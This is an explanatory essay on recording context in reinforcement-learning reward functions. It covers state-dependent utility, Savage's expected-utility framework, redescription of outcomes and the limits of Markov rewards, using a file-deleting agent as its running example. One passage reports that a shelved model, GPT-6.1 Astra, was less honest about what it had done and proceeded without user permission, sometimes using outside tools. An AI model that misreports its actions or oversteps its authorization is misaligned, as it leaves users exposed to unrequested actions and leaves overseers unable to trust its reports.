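# Recording context in AI reward functions when the relevant states cannot be enumerated

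## What a reward function is and what counts as context

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system, which researchers call an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each step, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. A designer uses it to convey what the agent should do in far more situations than anyone could supervise. This is difficult because the same outcome can be good in one situation and bad in another. Context is the facts about a situation that determine whether an outcome is good or bad.

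Suppose a software agent that manages a user's files deletes a folder. The deletion is right if the user asked for it and a backup exists, and wrong otherwise, even though the folder is gone in either case. Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome varies with the state in which it occurs. These two facts are easy enough to write into a reward function, but real tasks involve many more, including some that nobody has listed.

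### States, actions and total reward

The standard mathematical model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines it using six items: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward function *R*, a transition rule *T*, a discount factor *γ* and a start state *s*₀. A state describes the situation at a given moment, as far as the model represents it. For the file agent, it might record whether the folder exists, whether a backup exists and whether the user has asked for the deletion. Actions are the things the agent can do, such as deleting the folder or leaving it alone. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. After a delete command, the folder is nearly always gone, but occasionally it remains because another program has locked it.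 "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. An agent that follows a policy collects a reward at each step, and its total reward is

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later counts for 7.29. Because transitions involve chance, the policy is trained to maximize the average total over possible outcomes, which researchers call the policy's value. If two policies have the same value, the reward does not favour the one the user would prefer.

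### What a reward function can depend on

Reward functions differ in what they take as input, and that limits the distinctions they can draw.

| Form | Input | What it can tell apart | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*(*s*) | The current state | A folder that exists from one that does not | Whether the agent deleted the folder or it was never there |
| *R*(*s*, *a*) | The state and the action taken in it | A delete command with a backup in place from one without | Whether the command worked |
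| *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) | The state, the action and the next state | A deletion that succeeded from one that failed | A request that the user made and then withdrew, unless the state records it |
| *R*(history) | Every state and action so far | A standing request from a withdrawn one | Anything that the recorded states and actions leave out |

The first three forms are Markov rewards. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can replace *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) with *R*(*s*, *a*) by averaging over the next states, and the best policy stays the same. The average becomes inaccurate when the environment changes those probabilities. Suppose deletions fail one time in a hundred on the training machine and half the time on a busier one. An average computed for the first machine is wrong on the second, while a reward that depends on the actual result is still correct.

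A reward function could depend on the whole history, but Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With four states and two actions, there are eight state–action pairs, so ten steps allow up to 8¹⁰ sequences, more than a billion. Reward machines, finite automata that store a few chosen facts about the past, are a compromise between keeping the whole history and keeping none of it.

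A designer who has chosen the form *R*(*s*, *a*) for a reward function still has to decide what the state *s* records. If the state does not include the user's request, the reward cannot depend on the request.

### A reward for "folder deleted"

Suppose the designer writes a simple reward that gives some number *c* when the agent has deleted the folder and 0 when it has left the folder alone. Two facts matter, whether the user has asked for the deletion and whether a backup exists, so the agent can face four situations. In each it can delete the folder or leave it alone, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. The designer wants only the policy that deletes the folder when the user has asked and a backup exists, and leaves it alone in the other three situations.

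No value of *c* produces the intended behavior. If *c* is positive, the best policy deletes in all four situations. If *c* is negative, the best policy never deletes, even when the user has asked and the backup is there. If *c* is zero, all sixteen policies have the same value. In Abel and colleagues' terms, the reward fails to "realize" the task, which requires the acceptable policies to have a higher value than all the others.

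Giving the agent better information does not fix this. Even if its inputs include the request and the backup log, it gets no extra reward for using them. The reward itself has to depend on the two facts. If the reward is +1 for a deletion when both hold, −10 for any other deletion and 0 for leaving the folder alone, the wanted policy becomes the only optimal one. As long as the agent knows the facts, any positive reward for deleting when both hold and any negative rewards for deleting in the other three cases would have the same effect. When the agent is unsure, the sizes of the rewards matter too. With these numbers, deleting is better than leaving the folder alone only if the probability *p* that both facts hold satisfies *p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* must exceed 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

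The intended reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the imperfect version that the designer specifies and training maximizes. Abel and colleagues make a similar distinction in a thought experiment where a designer called Alice first chooses a task and then looks for a reward that conveys it to a learner called Bob. Alice may know every detail of the environment, while Bob has a much cruder picture of it. Even with full knowledge, it is awkward to assign numbers to outcomes. Abel and colleagues repeat an older complaint that it is hard to say what a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork costs in dollars. Designers also add rewards that are not part of the task, such as a small bonus for finding the right folder, because these "bread crumbs" speed up learning.

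*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, argues that a gap between the specified reward and the intended one is often unavoidable, and that a specified reward may match what people value in the circumstances the designer considered but not in others. This is too pessimistic for a task with two relevant facts, because the designer can write out the intended reward, but the argument gets stronger as the number of relevant facts grows.

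A designer can also get a proxy from data. A reward model is a trained model that scores a response to a prompt, and developers usually fit it to human comparisons. Its conditions are in learned parameters that nobody wrote, whereas in a hand-written reward function a person has chosen every condition and can read it directly.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, partly because of problems with authorization, the fact that separates a requested deletion from an unrequested one. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and fell short on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization" because it would proceed without asking the user for permission, at times with outside tools and services that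 might be unsafe. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The folder reward has a similar tension between an agent that always deletes and one that never does, but this similarity doesn't show that a faulty reward function caused Astra's behaviour. OpenAI did not attribute the behaviour to one, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports Jain as saying that the company would investigate the root cause.

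### Too many states to list

Writing a reward function for a realistic task raises three problems that the two-fact reward does not, and each needs a different remedy. The states may be too numerous to list, the designer may never have thought of some relevant states, and the reward function may be unable to observe a fact that everyone knows is relevant.

The most direct way to write a reward is a table with one row for each state. Suppose *n* yes-or-no facts bear on whether the deletion is right. Each added fact doubles the number of combinations, so the table needs 2ⁿ rows. Twenty facts give 1,048,576 rows, and thirty give about 1.07 billion. A person who judged one combination per second without stopping would finish the twenty-fact table in twelve days and the thirty-fact table in thirty-four years. Thirty facts is plausible for a folder, since the designer may need to consider who owns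 it, who else can write to it, whether a program has it open, how old the backup is and whether the user was looking at a different folder when giving the instruction.

Features shorten the table. A feature is a measured property of a state or history, such as "the user asked for this deletion" or "the newest backup is less than a day old". A reward built on features assigns its numbers to the feature values and disregards the rest of the state, so two yes-or-no features leave four rows however many other facts there are. Designers can save more by giving each feature a weight and adding up:

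*R* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

For thirty yes-or-no features this takes thirty-one weights in place of 1.07 billion entries.

One drawback is that states with the same feature values get the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. A backup on a separate server and a backup on the same failing disk both count as "a backup exists". If the distinction matters, the designer has to notice that and add a feature for it.

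Adding up features also requires each one to contribute the same amount in every context. For the folder, the weights *w*₀ = −1.5, *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1 give a deletion +0.5 when the user has asked and a backup exists, −0.5 when only one of these holds, and −1.5 when neither does. The signs are right, so an agent that knows the facts will behave well. But no choice of weights reproduces the intended rewards of +1 when both hold and −10 otherwise, because the user's request must then add 11 points if there is a backup and nothing if there is none.

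A sum with one fixed weight per feature cannot represent a feature that counts for an action in one context and against it in another. If a user lists some folders, for example, being on the list counts in favour of deletion when the instruction is "delete these" and against it when the instruction is "delete everything except these". The designer can fix this by adding a combined feature, "on the list, and the instruction was to delete the list". Each such addition makes the reward function longer, though, and one with a separate weight for every combination of thirty features is as long as the table it replaced.

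### States that never occurred to the designer

A patient designer could complete a long table but would still leave out any fact that never came to mind. Suppose a court has ordered the user's company to preserve a folder as evidence. The user, who has not heard of the order, asks the agent to delete the folder. A backup exists, but the company will overwrite it next month. The designer thought about requests and backups but never about court orders, so the reward function returns +1, as it would for any other requested deletion with a backup, and no error message appears.

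An unforeseen contingency is a situation the designer didn't think of when writing the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI accidents, in which a designer rewards a robot only for moving boxes and a vase turns up in its path. The reward function doesn't account for vases, so the robot ignores it. Most designers would immediately agree that the vase matters if asked, but someone has to think of the question first. Defining the reward in terms of features doesn't solve this, because the designer chooses the features from facts that did come to mind. The state itself may also omit relevant facts. If it has no entry for court orders, the model treats a folder protected by one and an ordinary folder as the same state, and even a complete table of rewards would not have separate rows for them.

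### Facts that the reward function cannot observe

In other cases the designer knows which fact matters but has no way to give it to the reward function. For example, the user may have given permission over the phone, while the program that computes the reward reads only the chat log. The table can be short and correct, with one row for "asked" and one for "did not ask", but the program can't use it because nothing in the log shows which row applies.

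The reward function must then give both cases the same number, which causes the same problem as with *c*. Suppose that a backup always exists and that users gave permission in 95 per cent of the cases that look alike in the log. The average intended reward over those cases is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. Because this is positive, an agent that is trained on the average and also sees only the log deletes every time and is wrong one time in twenty. If the permitted share is 90 per cent, the average falls to −0.1, so the agent never deletes and nine in ten users do not get the help they asked for.

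Contract writers face a similar obstacle and leave out conditions that a court could not verify at reasonable cost, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note in their comparison of contracts with reward functions. They compare these conditions to rewards that nobody knows how to implement because they depend on an unsolved learning problem. The phone call presents a different problem, which a better learning algorithm would not solve. The designer needs a record of the call, or an agent that asks the user to confirm in writing.

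## Putting the context into the description of the outcome

In the folder example, the reward for a deletion is +1 or −10, depending on the request and the backup. A designer could get the same result by describing the outcomes in more detail. "The folder is gone" would be split into outcomes such as "the folder is gone, as the user asked, and a backup exists" and "the folder is gone and nobody asked", each with one fixed value. Decision theorists call this redescription. They have argued about it for decades, because the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

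### Savage's framework

The statistician Leonard Savage published that theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) lists its four components: a set of states, a set of consequences (Savage's word for outcomes), a set of acts, and a person's preferences among the acts. An act is a function that gives a consequence for each state. In Savage's example, a man has to finish an omelet. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he does not know whether the sixth is good or rotten.

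| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a list of postulates, they match those of someone who has a probability *p* for each state and a utility *u* for each consequence, and who ranks every act *f* by its expected utility. Written for *n* states, this is

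*p*₁*u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + *p*₂*u*(*f*(*s*₂)) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*f*(*s*ₙ))

The theorem derives both *p* and *u* from the preferences. The function *u* takes only the consequence as input. If "the folder is gone" is a consequence, it has the same utility in all four combinations of request and backup, just as "folder deleted" has the same reward *c* in all four.

Savage compares consequences using constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. A person prefers *x* to *y* if she would rather get *x* in every state than *y* in every state. Two of his postulates keep this ranking from depending on the state. The third requires that someone who prefers *x* to *y* overall also prefers *x* to *y* given any event, except "null" events, where she does not mind what she gets. The fourth requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events she would rather bet on.

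### The husband's bets

Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, challenged the theory with the case of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through the case in detail. The operation will either cure Mrs Smith or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, and she would like to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result and tries to infer his probabilities from the bets he accepts. If she lives, *x* dollars have a utility of *x* for him. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change how much he values money.

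A cautious husband would become more averse to risk if his wife died. The utility of *x* dollars to him is *x* if she lives and √*x* if she dies, and he thinks the chances are even. He can bet on her death or on an event of probability 1/10, such as her surviving and a one-in-five draw also coming up. With a prize of $100, the bet on the less likely event has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death has one of 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he chooses the less likely event. With a prize of $9, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on her death. His beliefs are the same in both cases, but his choices imply different answers about which event is more likely, which violates the fourth postulate.

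If his wife died, an ascetic husband would give up worldly things and regard money as a burden, so *x* dollars would have a utility of −*x* to him. He would rather win nothing than win $1 on her death. His bets therefore make her death look less likely than something impossible, and he violates the third postulate.

If a husband would be devastated by his wife's death, nothing would matter to him afterwards and every sum of money would have the same utility. Bets that pay if she dies are worthless to him, so Savage's method gives her death a probability of zero, although he puts it at one half. A husband who would only be downhearted would carry on but enjoy money half as much. He also thinks the chances are even, but he is indifferent between getting $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies, so the method gives her survival a probability of 2/3.

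The cautious and the ascetic husband each break one of Savage's postulates, so the theorist can tell that something is wrong, but the devastated and the downhearted husband satisfy all of them. With either of these two, Mrs Smith would receive a wrong estimate of her chances, and no one could detect the mistake from her husband's bets.

### Savage's reply

According to Baccelli's summary of the published letters, Savage replied that the case misdescribes the consequences. Mr Smith is choosing among combinations such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed". These are different consequences, so it is unsurprising that he values them differently.

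The argument behind this reply applies to any outcome whose value varies over a known set of states. Suppose an outcome *X* is worth 10 in state *s* and 4 in state *t*. We can replace it with two outcomes, "*X* in *s*", worth 10, and "*X* in *t*", worth 4. An act that used to lead to *X* in both states now leads to "*X* in *s*" if *s* is the true state and to "*X* in *t*" if *t* is. Its expected utility is still 10*p*(*s*) + 4*p*(*t*), but each new outcome has only one value, so utility no longer depends on the state.

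Savage did something similar in his book. In his example, a woman going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but she does not know whether the picnic will be near water or near a tennis court. She would rather own the suit at the beach and the racket at the court, so Savage does not treat owning the item as the consequence. Gaifman and Liu report that he prefers payoffs such as "a refreshing swim with friends", or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim.

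Describing the outcome takes more thought in the picnic example than in the operation example. Anyone can attach the state to a sum of money without knowing what Mr Smith cares about, but Savage had to work out why the bathing suit was worth having before he could name the swim as the outcome. His description is also shorter, because it leaves out everything about the location that does not affect the swim. In the folder example, a designer can likewise write "deleted in situation 3", or work out what is bad about situation 3 and write "the user has lost the only copy". The economist Dietrich, who studies how people's concepts of outcomes and states change as they become aware of more, describes Savage's ideal as outcomes that capture everything that ultimately matters.

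### Combinations that cannot occur

Savage's theorem requires preferences over a very large set of acts, and putting the context into the description of the outcome adds impossible acts to that set. Baccelli's example is an act that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in every state, including those in which the operation fails.

The folder example shows how quickly impossible acts accumulate. It has four situations, and in each the folder can be gone or still there, so attaching the situation to the outcome gives eight outcomes. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to assign one of these outcomes to each situation. Only sixteen give every situation an outcome that can occur in it, and these are the policies the designer was choosing from at the start. The other 4,080 include all eight of the constant acts that Savage uses to compare outcomes, so nobody could offer a person a choice between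 two constant acts.

Some acts are incoherent even when the context is not put into the description of the outcome. In *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, Schipper (2016) takes a state to specify what each available action would lead to. With two actions, owning a firm or not owning it, and two consequences, $100 or nothing, there are four states and sixteen acts. Only four of these acts are coherent, meaning that in every state some action would lead to the consequence the act assigns to that state. "Get $100 whatever happens" is incoherent because in one state neither action pays. Schipper also quotes an example from Aumann's letter: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise."

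A theorist could drop the states that cause trouble, drop the incoherent acts, or ask people to rank those acts anyway. Schipper finds that each option limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) gives each state its own set of consequences, arguing that a common set makes no sense when there is a risk of death or serious injury. To recover probabilities, it then has to consider hypothetical choices about how likely the states are.

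Gaifman and Liu reply that the theory needs only two constant acts, a better one *c*₁ and a worse one *c*₀. If a person would rather receive *c*₁ when *E* happens than when *F* happens, and *c*₀ otherwise, she regards *E* as more probable than *F*. Savage's construction turns these comparisons into numerical probabilities. For any act that ranks between *c*₀ and *c*₁, there is some event for which she is indifferent between the act and a gamble that gives her *c*₁ if the event happens and *c*₀ if it does not. The probability of that event is the act's utility. If the man with the omelet is indifferent between breaking the egg into the bowl and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of *c*₁ and *c*₀ otherwise, the act has a utility of 0.7, and he does not have to imagine a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg to arrive at that number.

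Gaifman and Liu's method covers problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences, which seems enough for practical decisions, but it does not help with Mr Smith's case. If *c*₁ is $100 and *c*₀ is nothing, his bets still imply a probability of 2/3 that his wife survives, because $100 is not worth the same to him in both states. Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, uses "essentially constant" acts, which lead to different consequences in different states but have the same utility in all of them. He builds them by mixing the best act with the worst. No single consequence then has to be available in every state, but equal utility across states is still part of how he represents the preferences.

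### Redescription without limits

Another objection, from Baccelli, is that redescription rules out state-dependent utility altogether, even where economists use the idea without difficulty. In insurance, for example, the value of money may depend on a person's health. Savage presented his third and fourth postulates as conditions that someone's preferences might violate, but after redescription no one's preferences can violate them.

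Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone who is offered a small, a medium and a large piece of cake takes the medium piece. Offered only the small and the medium piece, the same person takes the small one, because it is polite not to take the largest piece. This violates a basic consistency condition, that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen when other options are removed. But if the medium piece is described as "next-to-largest piece" in the first menu and "largest piece" in the second, it is no longer the same option in both, so the condition does not apply.

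But people who have no such explanation can use this defence too. A file agent that carried out deletion requests on Mondays and ignored them on Tuesdays would also count as consistent, because "deleted on a Monday" and "deleted on a Tuesday" would be different outcomes.

The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that, roughly, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The size of the other pieces of cake may count, because taking the largest piece is rude, but the day of the week normally may not. This limit blocks the Monday defence only for someone who has already decided what it is reasonable to care about. A reward designer who follows Broome therefore has to decide that requests and backups matter before redescribing outcomes to include them.

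Baccelli and Mongin want more than such principles, so they test whether a redescription holds up when it is developed with the tools of decision theory. Redescription works for Sen's examples, though only in the trivial way just described. The Allais paradox is harder. The economist Maurice Allais thought that a reasonable person could prefer a guaranteed 100 million francs to a gamble that offers a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, and yet prefer a 10 per cent chance of 500 million to an 11 per cent chance of 100 million. No assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both choices. One might redescribe the 1 per cent outcome as "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed fortune", which is worse than plain nothing. When Baccelli and Mongin develop this redescription with existing theories of regret and disappointment,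 they can preserve the axiom that Allais attacked or reproduce the choices he defended, but not both.

In response, the philosopher Schwarz suggests keeping the simple expected-utility rule and constraining the utility function instead. This seems the better way to think about rewards. A set of outcomes detailed enough to accommodate any behaviour does little harm if something else restricts the values assigned to those outcomes. A designer who builds a reward from a few features has imposed such a restriction, because the day of the week, for example, cannot affect a reward that has no feature for it.

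Restrictions on values do not help with states that are missing from the list. People can use "*X* in state *s*" as an outcome only if they have thought of *s*, and neither Savage's reply nor Broome's principle would help them notice a court order they had overlooked.

### Choices reveal only a product

The downhearted husband's bets were misleading because they reflected his beliefs and his values together. The problem is general, as Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows with a short derivation. Suppose a person gives state *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and values outcomes in that state by a utility function *U*ᵢ. She ranks acts by the sum of the products *p*ᵢ*U*ᵢ over all the states. Now take any other probabilities *q*ᵢ that leave no state at zero, and define new utilities

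*V*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*U*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ

Then *q*ᵢ*V*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*U*ᵢ in every state, so every act has the same expected utility as before. A person with beliefs *q* and values *V* would make the same choices as one with beliefs *p* and values *U*.

For the downhearted husband, *p* is 1/2 for each state, and a dollar has a utility of 1 if his wife lives and 1/2 if she dies. If *q* is 2/3 for the state where she lives and 1/3 for the state where she dies, the new utility of a dollar is 0.75 in both. His bets look like those of a man who values money equally in both states and thinks his wife has a 2/3 chance of surviving the operation.

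Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane published an example in 1990 in which it seems harmless to assume that a dollar has the same value in every state. There are three possible exchange rates between the dollar and the yen. A trader is indifferent among three tickets, each of which pays one dollar at a different rate and nothing at the other two. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must think the three rates are equally likely.

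But the tickets are also worth 100, 125 and 150 yen in the states where they pay. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, her indifference means that 100*q*₁ = 125*q*₂ = 150*q*₃. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this gives a different answer.

| Exchange rate | Probability if a dollar has constant value | Probability if a yen has constant value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 = 100 yen | 1/3 | .4054 |
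| $1 = 125 yen | 1/3 | .3243 |
| $1 = 150 yen | 1/3 | .2703 |

The two columns fit the same preferences. A dollar and a yen cannot both have constant value while the rate between them varies, and the trader's choices give no reason to treat one rather than the other as constant. Someone who assumes the dollar is constant will conclude that the trader has no view about the rate, while someone who assumes the yen is constant will conclude that the trader expects a weak dollar.

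*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that representations with state-dependent utility can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, so the two columns need not describe the same state of mind. The difference would matter to Mrs Smith, because she wants her husband's actual estimate.

Including the state in each outcome's description does not make it possible to compare values across states, because no outcome can then occur in two states and have its value held constant between them. The comparison would require impossible acts, which produce an outcome labelled with one state in a different state.

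Separating Mr Smith's beliefs from his values takes evidence beyond ordinary bets. Baccelli describes a method due to Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that asks him to rank lotteries with stated probabilities, for example a 30 per cent chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and a 70 per cent chance of "$100 and the operation has failed". Because the lottery supplies the probabilities, his own beliefs play no part, and his ranking shows what money is worth to him in each state. His bets reveal the products of his beliefs and these utilities, so dividing by the utilities gives his beliefs. This works for the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. For the devastated husband, it shows only that he ignores bets on his wife's death because of his values and not because he thinks her death impossible. The drawback is that the method relies on what he says he would prefer, since he never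 actually chooses between different chances of her survival.

Another approach uses cases where people can influence which state occurs, which decision theorists call moral hazard. Some decision theorists have held that choices can separate belief from value only in these cases. Baccelli argues that such influence is sufficient under certain assumptions but not necessary, and that some alternatives to expected utility are less exposed to the problem.

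### What this means for a reward function

A reward of the form *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) already takes the state as an input, so the designer can add context to the description of an outcome without changing the form of the function. She can give −10 to "folder gone, no backup" without deciding what that outcome would be worth in a state where a backup exists, because training only scores transitions that happen. The probabilities come from the environment, so she doesn't have to infer them from anyone's preferences. The objections about constant acts and impossible combinations therefore matter much less for a hand-written reward than for Savage's theory.

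The worry about triviality also applies here. Any policy that picks one action in each state is optimal under a reward of +1 for that action and 0 for every other. Such a reward can justify the Monday agent as easily as a good one, and to write one for a good agent, the designer must already know the right action in every state.

Putting the context into the description of the outcome also depends on *s* being complete. For example, "deleted with the user's permission" is a usable outcome only if *s* records whether the user gave permission, including over the phone.

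When a designer infers the reward from someone's choices, being unable to separate belief from value becomes a practical problem. Suppose a program watches an administrator decide whether to carry out users' deletion requests. She cannot see whether a folder has a backup, but she believes that 95 per cent do. She values a deletion at +1 with a backup and −10 without one. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5. The sum is positive, so she deletes. Even if the program observes enough choices to work out both products, it cannot determine how much of each comes from her beliefs and how much from her values. If it assumes that she thinks a backup is 50 per cent likely, it divides both products by 0.5 and infers values of +1.9 and −1.

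An agent trained on the inferred values behaves correctly as long as it knows whether a backup exists. When it is unsure, it deletes if the probability *p* of a backup satisfies 1.9*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, which is true when *p* is above about 34 per cent. By the administrator's values, it should delete only if *p* exceeds 91 per cent. The program inferred that she cared little about lost files, when in fact she was confident in the backups. People who compare AI responses without knowing the user's circumstances create a similar ambiguity, because they must guess the missing facts.

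More choices under the same uncertainty would not correct the error, because the designer would infer the same two products from them. The designer could show the administrator the backup log before she decides, so that her choice doesn't depend on a guess about the backup. If no log exists, the designer could ask her how likely she thinks a backup is and use that figure in place of 0.5, but the inferred reward would then be only as accurate as her answer.

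## Rewards that depend on the past

Much of the context that determines whether a deletion is right lies in the past, such as whether someone made a backup and whether the user gave permission and later withdrew it. A Markov reward ignores earlier history, so it can depend on these facts only if the state records them. A designer can add them to the state, but must first decide which parts of the past to keep, and each added fact makes the state space larger.

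### A state that does not record the backup

Suppose the state records only whether the folder exists. The agent can back up the folder or delete it, and deletion ends the task. The user wants the agent to back up the folder once and then delete it. Because the state is the same before and after a backup, the designer can set only two rewards, *b* for backing up and *r* for deleting. The table compares three plans for *γ* = 0.9 and *r* = 1.

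| Plan | Total reward | With *b* = 0.05 | With *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | *r* | 1 | 1 |
| Back up once, then delete | *b* + *γr* | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Back up for ever | *b*/(1 − *γ*) | 0.5 | 2 |

Backing up once is better than deleting immediately if *b* > (1 − *γ*)*r*, which is 0.1 here. Backing up forever is better than backing up once under the same condition. The first backup returns the agent to its starting state, so if one backup was worth making, another is too. The plan the user wants is therefore never the single best one, whatever *b* and *r* are.

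This state limits the agent as well as the reward. A policy that depends only on this state must choose the same action whenever the folder exists, so it cannot back up the folder and then delete it.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues study this limit in general, using three definitions of a task. The first is a set of acceptable policies. The second is a partial ordering of policies, which might rank some as great, good or bad and leave the rest unranked. The third is a partial ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. This ordering can express a preference for reaching a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal within twenty. For each definition, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

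An example with two states and two actions is enough to show this. Suppose the agent files a folder's documents every morning and its images every evening, each time on disk A or disk B. The user only cares that the documents and images are on the same disk, so "always A" and "always B" are acceptable and the two mixed policies are not.

Let *x*ᴀ and *x*ʙ be the rewards for using each disk in the morning, and *y*ᴀ and *y*ʙ the rewards in the evening. Morning and evening alternate whatever the agent does, so a policy's value is its total for one day divided by 1 − *γ*². The daily totals are:

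| Policy | Total for one day |
|---|---|
| Always A | *x*ᴀ + *γy*ᴀ |
| Always B | *x*ʙ + *γy*ʙ |
| A in the morning, B in the evening | *x*ᴀ + *γy*ʙ |
| B in the morning, A in the evening | *x*ʙ + *γy*ᴀ |

The first two totals have the same sum as the last two. Suppose "always A" and "always B" are both optimal, each with a daily total of *M*. The totals of the two mixed policies then add up to 2*M*. Since *M* is the highest possible total, neither can exceed it, so each must equal *M*. Both mixed policies are therefore also optimal, and the reward does not rule them out.

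Letting the acceptable policies differ in value does not help. If each of them had a higher total than both mixed policies, the totals of the two acceptable policies would add up to more than those of the two mixed policies, which is impossible.

Abel and colleagues used the reverse of this task, in which only the mixed policies are acceptable, and found that no choice of transition rule or discount factor makes it expressible. A larger example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible sets in nearly every setting. The share of sets that were expressible fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the tasks were random, these results are weak evidence of how often the problem affects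 tasks that people want done. For a known, finite environment, a designer can check a particular task with Abel and colleagues' algorithm, which finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

The theorem does not affect a designer who wants one particular policy and can reward the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. The reward then has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

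### Several objectives, risk and what remains possible

With this stricter definition, Skalse and Abate identify three classes of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express.

Tasks with several objectives are one class. A user might want the agent to free as much disk space as possible while keeping the average number of lost files below a limit. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. A limit cannot be expressed as a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. With a fixed penalty per lost file, the agent would trade files for disk space at the same rate no matter how many it had already lost. The same result shows that a single Markov reward generally cannot rank policies by their worst objective, or use a second objective only to break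 ties in the first.

Another class involves risk. Someone might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this caution by applying a concave function to the total, so that further gains count for less. With a square root, the certain option is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate show that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward's totals are a curved function of another's. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which the state may not record.

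Skalse and Abate's proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment never produces. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, curved functions are possible because the state reveals the whole past. They give this exception little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to another.

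The remaining class, which they call modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do. Their example is the instruction always to be able to return to the start state. For the file agent, a similar instruction might be never to leave the user unable to restore a folder. In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which restoration is possible and write an ordinary reward. But if the instruction depends on the transition rule, no single ordinary reward expresses it in every environment. For example, a list written for a machine that keeps deleted files for a month is wrong for one that erases them every night.

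Recording more of the past helps with only some of these tasks. An agent that stores its running total and the time can be rewarded for the square root of its final total. Memory does not help with a limit on the average number of lost files, because the average is taken over many runs and a history covers only one. The agent also cannot tell from memory whether a new machine erases deleted files every night. Skalse and Abate point to specialized algorithms for such tasks.

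### Adding memory

The usual fix in the backup example is to add one bit to the state, which is 0 until someone makes a backup and 1 afterwards. The designer can then give −10 for a deletion when the bit is 0, +1 when it is 1, and nothing for the backup itself. With *γ* = 0.9, deleting at once earns −10, backing up forever earns 0, and backing up once before deleting earns 0.9, so the plan the user wants now earns the most. In the filing task, the state can store the morning's disk, and the reward can depend on whether the evening's choice matches it. This is redescription applied to the past, which in the backup example splits "deleted" into "deleted after a backup" and "deleted before one".

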